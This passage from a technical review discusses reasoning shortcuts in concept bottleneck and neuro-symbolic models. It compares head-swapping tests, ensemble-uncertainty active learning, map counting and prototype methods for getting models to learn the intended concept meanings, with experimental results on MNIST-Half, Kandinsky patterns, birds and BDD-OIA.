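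The concept combinations are easy to know when a simulator generates scenes from chosen concepts. For photographs, someone has to look at some of the images, which requires a small amount of concept annotation. The counters also assume that each input shows one true concept assignment and that each assignment has one label. countrss covers every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA.

### Swapping concept detectors between models

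Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose a test that uses trained models and task labels. They train several concept bottleneck models independently, each with a *detector*, which predicts the concepts, and a *head*, which turns them into a label. They then pair the detector of one model with the head of another and measure how much accuracy falls. If "gray legs" means the same thing in both models, either head should work with either detector. If a detector and its head have learned an encoding that the other models don't share, accuracy will fall when that detector is paired with a different head.

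On the bird photographs, where the models trained with full concept labels, swapping lowered accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, from 70.7% to 70.2%. In a more revealing experiment, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used drawings of colored shapes, with ten yes-or-no concepts and five classes, and varied the weight of the concept labels in the training objective.

| Weight of the concept labels | Accuracy with own head | Accuracy with another model's head | Concepts that match the true labels |
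|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With a low weight, the models still classified nearly every drawing correctly, but their concepts matched the true ones about half the time, which is roughly chance for yes-or-no concepts. When a model used another model's head, accuracy fell close to the 20% expected from guessing among five classes. Measuring this drop required no concept labels, and it revealed a failure that could not be seen from ordinary accuracy.

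Training one detector jointly with five heads reduced the problem. Each head received the concepts with a random fifth removed, so no head could depend on a single concept. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy after swapping rose from 26.1% to 48.6%, but only 62.3% of the concepts matched the true ones.

A weak detector can be mistaken for an incompatible one. On the bird photographs, one detector reached 67.5% accuracy with its own head, while the other four reached between 71.2% and 71.8%. With other models' heads, the weak detector reached between 66.3% and 66.9%. The published measure compares this with the accuracy of the model each head came from, which gives a drop of more than four points. The drop from the detector's accuracy with its own head is about one point, and this is the better measure of whether the concepts mean the same thing.

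Like an ensemble, the test can also give false reassurance. If every model learns to classify pedestrians as red lights, every head is trained with that meaning, and swapping heads doesn't hurt performance. But if a model with a learned head gets no concept labels at all, nothing ties its first output to "red" rather than "square", so independently trained models would almost always fail the test, whatever concepts they had learned.

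A more basic limit applies to neuro-symbolic predictors, whose head is a fixed set of rules shared by all the models. Every network with a consistent map gives the right training labels under those rules, so exchanging the networks doesn't affect training accuracy. In the XOR task, a network that reads the digits correctly and one that swaps them would both pass, but comparing their concept predictions directly would reveal the difference.

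For these predictors, an unfamiliar rule is a closer equivalent of an unfamiliar head. A designer could keep a network trained on the sums of MNIST-Half, change the rule to the product of the two digits, and collect labels for a few products. Shortcut A reads 2 × 4 as 3 × 3 and answers 9 instead of 8, while shortcut B reads 2 × 3 as 4 × 1 and answers 4 instead of 6. Product labels for these two pairs would expose either shortcut without a label on any single digit. A network that passed this test could still have a shortcut that satisfies both rules, and a solver could check whether one exists.

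## Using concept uncertainty to choose what to annotate

An ensemble or a solver can show that a concept's meaning is ambiguous, but resolving the ambiguity usually requires people to label concepts. *Active learning* is a way to reduce the number of labels needed. The designer trains the model on the available labels, uses its predictions to choose the next examples for a person to annotate, and trains it again. Designers commonly choose the examples about which the model is least certain. This suits shortcut-aware models, which should be least certain about the concepts that need labels.

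Marconato and colleagues proposed two selection rules along with bears:

- Find the input whose whole assignment has the highest entropy, and ask for the true value of every concept in it.
- Find the single concept, on any input, with the highest entropy, and ask only for that value.

In a scene where the car must stop, a model might split its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" but be sure about the green light. Under the whole-assignment rule, the annotator answers three questions, and the one about the green light is unnecessary. Under the single-concept rule, the annotator might answer only whether there is a pedestrian. If there is none, the stop label implies a red light, but if there is one, the light may or may not be red, because the car would stop either way.

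The paper describes both entropies as easy to compute because the network predicts each concept independently. That is true of a single network, but the concepts are not independent in an ensemble's average prediction, so computing the entropy of a whole assignment requires summing over all possible assignments. There are nine for an object with three possible shapes and three possible colors, but about 2.1 million for a BDD-OIA image. On a task that large, a designer would have to estimate the entropy from samples or use the single-concept rule.

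### What one label is worth

MNIST-Half shows how little annotation can be needed. Its three consistent maps agree on images of a 0 or a 1 and disagree on all other images.

| Annotated image | Readings under the three maps | Entropy with equal weights | Maps left after the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.10 | 1 |
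| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | 1.10 | 1 |

One true label on a 2, a 3 or a 4 rules out both shortcuts, because the training sums then determine the other digits, but a label on a 0 or a 1 rules out neither. The entropy rule picks a useful digit even if the ensemble contains only the two shortcuts, since they also disagree on 2, 3 and 4.

Random choice does nearly as well here. If 6 of every 14 training digits are 0s and 1s, which are already settled, a designer who picks at random needs 1.75 labels on average to reach an open digit, while one who picks by uncertainty needs one. Choosing by uncertainty saves more labels as the share of settled digits grows. If only 1 digit in 100 were open, random choice would need about 100 labels on average.

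These counts assume that the network reads all images of a 2 in the same way. A real network can learn to read the one annotated 2 correctly and still read the others as 3s, so it may need more than one label.

### The Kandinsky experiment

Marconato and colleagues tested the idea on a task based on Kandinsky patterns. Each image contains three objects, each a red, blue or yellow square, circle or triangle. The model sees two images that share a pattern and must decide whether a third shares it too. Two images match if their colors follow the same pattern (all the same, two alike, or all different) or if their shapes do. The training set has 4,000 examples with nine objects each. The network processes one object at a time, cropped from its image.

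The rule doesn't refer to any particular color or shape, so the network can permute the three colors, permute the three shapes, or exchange colors with shapes. That gives at least 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 consistent maps. In one shortcut that appeared in training, the network classified red objects as squares, blue ones as circles and yellow ones as triangles.

The experiment started with concept labels for 10 red squares, without which the network could not learn the task. Given these labels, it reached the best possible label accuracy by learning a shortcut. Each round then added shape and color labels for the 10 objects with the highest entropy. For bears, this was the entropy of the average prediction of five ensemble members.

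Two comparison methods used a single DeepProbLog network. One selected objects by that network's own entropy, and the other selected 10 objects at random.

With bears, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 queries. Both comparison methods leveled off at about 75%.

The single network's entropy was no better than chance because label training had made the network confident in its shortcut. Suppose it classifies a clear red circle as a blue square with probability 0.999 and a slightly odd-looking red square correctly with probability 0.99. The entropies are about 0.01 and 0.06, so the red square would go to the annotator, although the starting labels already covered red squares. Entropy here ranks images by small irregularities in their appearance, while disagreement among ensemble members would put the red circle first.

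### How much of the gain came from selection

The experiment did not include a bears ensemble with randomly chosen labels, which weakens the evidence for the selection rule. The gain could come from choosing better objects, from training five diverse networks, or from both. The weight on the concept labels in the loss was also tuned separately, to 25 for the single network and 10 for bears.

The choice of objects may not fully explain the results. The 10 red squares reduce the 72 maps to 8. A label on a red circle would reduce these to 2, and a label on any blue or yellow object would then leave only the intended map. If the nine kinds of object are equally common, 10 objects drawn at random determine every concept more than 99.9% of the time. Yet accuracy with random selection was still about 75% after 50 objects. The random labels almost certainly contained enough information, but the single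 network failed to use it. It may have fitted the annotated objects as exceptions, or the label loss on thousands of other examples may have kept it in its shortcut. An ensemble that already contains several interpretations of the concepts might be easier to correct.

All the evidence also comes from one synthetic task with clean images. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty of either bears or NeSyDM to choose queries, but the Kandinsky experiment is still the main test of this idea on a predictor with fixed rules.

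### When high entropy points to the wrong label

Entropy also rises on unclear images. Suppose three ensemble members are given a smudged 0 from MNIST-Half, and each gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half. Their average prediction has entropy 0.69. On a clear 2, two members are certain of a 3 and one is certain of a 4, so the entropy is 0.64. The entropy rule would choose the smudged 0, even though its label would not rule out any of the three maps.

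Subtracting the average of the members' entropies fixes this example. The smudged 0's score drops to zero, and the clear 2's stays at 0.64. The subtraction works less well when members are trained to be uncertain, as on BDD-OIA.

Choosing several objects at once can also produce redundant labels, because a label on one object may settle the concept of another. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, the digits are 0 to 3, and the rules require that 0 and 3 add up to 3, that 1 and 2 add up to 3, and that no two digits share a value. Eight maps satisfy these rules, and all four digits are equally uncertain. A label on 0 also settles 3 and leaves two maps, and a label on 1 then settles the rest. A designer who chose two digits in one batch might pick 0 and 3, and the second label would add no information. In the Kandinsky experiment, the 10 most uncertain objects in a round could likewise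 all have been of the same kind.

### Counting the maps a label rules out

A solver can measure the value of a label directly. The condition comes from *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025): a map survives annotation only if it gives every annotated concept its true value. A selection rule could use it as follows:

1. List the consistent maps.
2. For each concept value that could receive a label, count the maps that read it correctly.
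3. Annotate an example of the value with the fewest surviving maps.
4. Delete the maps that this label rules out, and repeat until one is left.

You can compute this count without a trained network. In MNIST-Half, there are three survivors for the digit 0 or 1, and one for each other digit.

Takemura and colleagues propose a similar rule that picks the concept on which the listed maps give the most distinct values. The number of labels it needs is at most the number of shortcuts, and at most the number of concepts on which the maps disagree. But it doesn't account for how many maps give each value. Suppose 10 maps are left. On one concept, five give the right value and five give the same wrong value. On another, eight give the right value and the other two give different wrong values. Their rule picks the second concept because it has three values, and labelling it leaves eight maps. A rule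 that counts how many maps would remain picks the first concept, and labelling that leaves five.

A raw count of the remaining maps can also mislead. Suppose each MNIST-Half image also had a background in one of five colors that the sum never uses. The network could read each color as any of the five, so labeling one color would leave a fifth of the maps, while labeling a 2 would leave a third. Both the map count and entropy would favor labeling the color, even though that settles only one color and labeling the 2 settles three digits. It is better to count how many concept values each label settles. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (2026) uses a related idea in a different setting, where a language model annotates examples for a smaller model. It scores uncertainty separately for each concept and gives more weight to concepts that are central in a graph of concept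 dependencies.

How much a label can rule out also depends on the network. In the driving example, a network that can treat every assignment separately has 27 consistent maps for "stop" scenes. Annotating a scene with only a pedestrian leaves 9 maps, adding one with only a red light leaves 3, and adding one with both leaves 1. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) derives the general result that concept labels sharply reduce the number of shortcuts, but removing all of them takes substantial annotation.

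No selection rule helps much if every concept needs its own label, as in the solver's repair of BDD-OIA. Takemura and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of labels is NP-hard when one label may fix several concepts, and they found no significant overall difference between greedy and random repair in their experiments. A solver can identify which concepts need labels, but not which of 16,000 dashcam images would be best for learning them.

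### An experiment on real photographs

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) tested using a concept bottleneck model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to annotate. Their method takes image features from a large pretrained vision model and adds a *Gaussian process* for each concept, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to labeled examples and becomes less certain far from them. Training started with 40 annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds.

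On four datasets of rendered objects, faces, birds and skin lesions, choosing what to annotate by uncertainty improved the concepts more than choosing at random. Even with random choice, the approach beat the competing methods, so the pretrained features accounted for much of the gain. On the bird photographs, choosing by uncertainty gave a concept F1 of 0.82 with 7% of the training images annotated. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 0.70 with the same share and 0.86 with every image annotated.

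This supports using uncertainty to choose what to label in realistic images, but that uncertainty came from having too few labeled examples. The models had no rules that could leave a concept's meaning ambiguous, so the experiment does not show that the method would find reasoning shortcuts.

### Labeling a few examples in advance

A designer can also label one example of every concept value before training, instead of using uncertainty to select what to label. *Right for the Right Reasons* does this with *prototypes*. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a concept value's prototype is the average of the lists for its labeled images. For a new image, the probability of each value falls with the squared distance between the image's list and that value's prototype. Label training can still change the lists, but it acts through their distances to the prototypes.

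The table shows the results for DeepProbLog. The middle column is a control in which an ordinary network was pretrained on the same labeled images. For the first two tasks, it was also pretrained on more than 150 altered copies of those images.

| Task | Labeled images | No concept labels | Ordinary network, pretrained | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Even-Odd, concept accuracy | 10 | 8% | 64% | 97% |
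| Kand-Logic, concept accuracy | 9 | 39% | 92% | 94% |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 126 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

On Kand-Logic, another task with three shapes and three colors, nine labeled images brought the concepts to 94%, and even the pretrained network without prototypes reached 92%. The bears experiment used 10 starting labels and 50 queries to pass 90%. The tasks differ, but the gap in labeling is large enough to count against choosing what to annotate by uncertainty when the concepts are few and look alike from one image to the next.

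Prototypes doubled a very low score on BDD-OIA, and the spread between runs (0.15) was about as large as the score. A pedestrian can be near or far, in daylight or at night, so the images of one concept may not form a single cluster around a prototype.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) introduces Soft-PNet, which uses one labeled image per concept value, plus altered copies. A program stores assignments of concept values that satisfy the rules. For each training example, Soft-PNet keeps several stored assignments that give the right label and weights them by how well the images match the prototypes. If a 4 next to a 6 has the label 10, the candidates include (2, 8) and (5, 5), but (4, 6) gets the most weight because the images look most like the labeled 4 and 6. The network then trains toward the weighted candidates, and the designer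 does not need to write a new loss function for each task.

The table gives concept accuracy in percent over ten runs. In Visual Sudoku, the model decides whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid.

| Task | Stored assignments or similar, no labeled examples | Prototypes with the Semantic Loss | Soft-PNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Even-Odd | 27.3 | 85.4 | 96.4 |
| Visual Sudoku | 31.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
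| Kand-Logic | not applicable | 91.5 | 90.3 |

Soft-PNet also took 14% to 50% less time per pass through the training data than prototypes with the Semantic Loss. The quality of Soft-PNet depends on how well the stored assignments cover the possible ones. Galván-López and colleagues have not yet tried it on BDD-OIA.

The 85.4% for prototypes with the Semantic Loss is well below the 98% in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and its standard deviation was 17 points. Galván-López and colleagues attribute the spread to runs that learned shortcuts, so one example per concept value doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the intended meaning.

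### When choosing by uncertainty is worth its cost

Choosing what to annotate by uncertainty requires training an ensemble and updating it after every round of labels. This makes little sense for handwritten digits, since a person can label 50 images in a few minutes. It makes more sense when each label needs an expert or each image needs many labels. For example, annotating 21 concepts in each of a thousand dashcam images takes 21,000 labels.

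Concept uncertainty could also help when the designer cannot supply a labeled example of every concept value. On Kand-Logic, the prototype method's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no labeled example, and to 0.42 when two had none, still above plain DeepProbLog's 0.25. If a rare kind of obstacle is missing from the starting examples, disagreement within an ensemble could flag images of it for annotation.

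Better selection would be most valuable on BDD-OIA, because the concepts were learned poorly from a fixed set of 126 images. But concept uncertainty is also least reliable there, since even a bears ensemble's confidence in single concepts was poorly calibrated.

A designer could combine the two approaches by labeling one example of each concept value, training several prototype networks from different starting points, and spending the remaining annotation budget on images to which the networks assign different concepts. When only some runs learn shortcuts, as on MNIST-Even-Odd, this disagreement would show which concepts remained ambiguous after the first labels.
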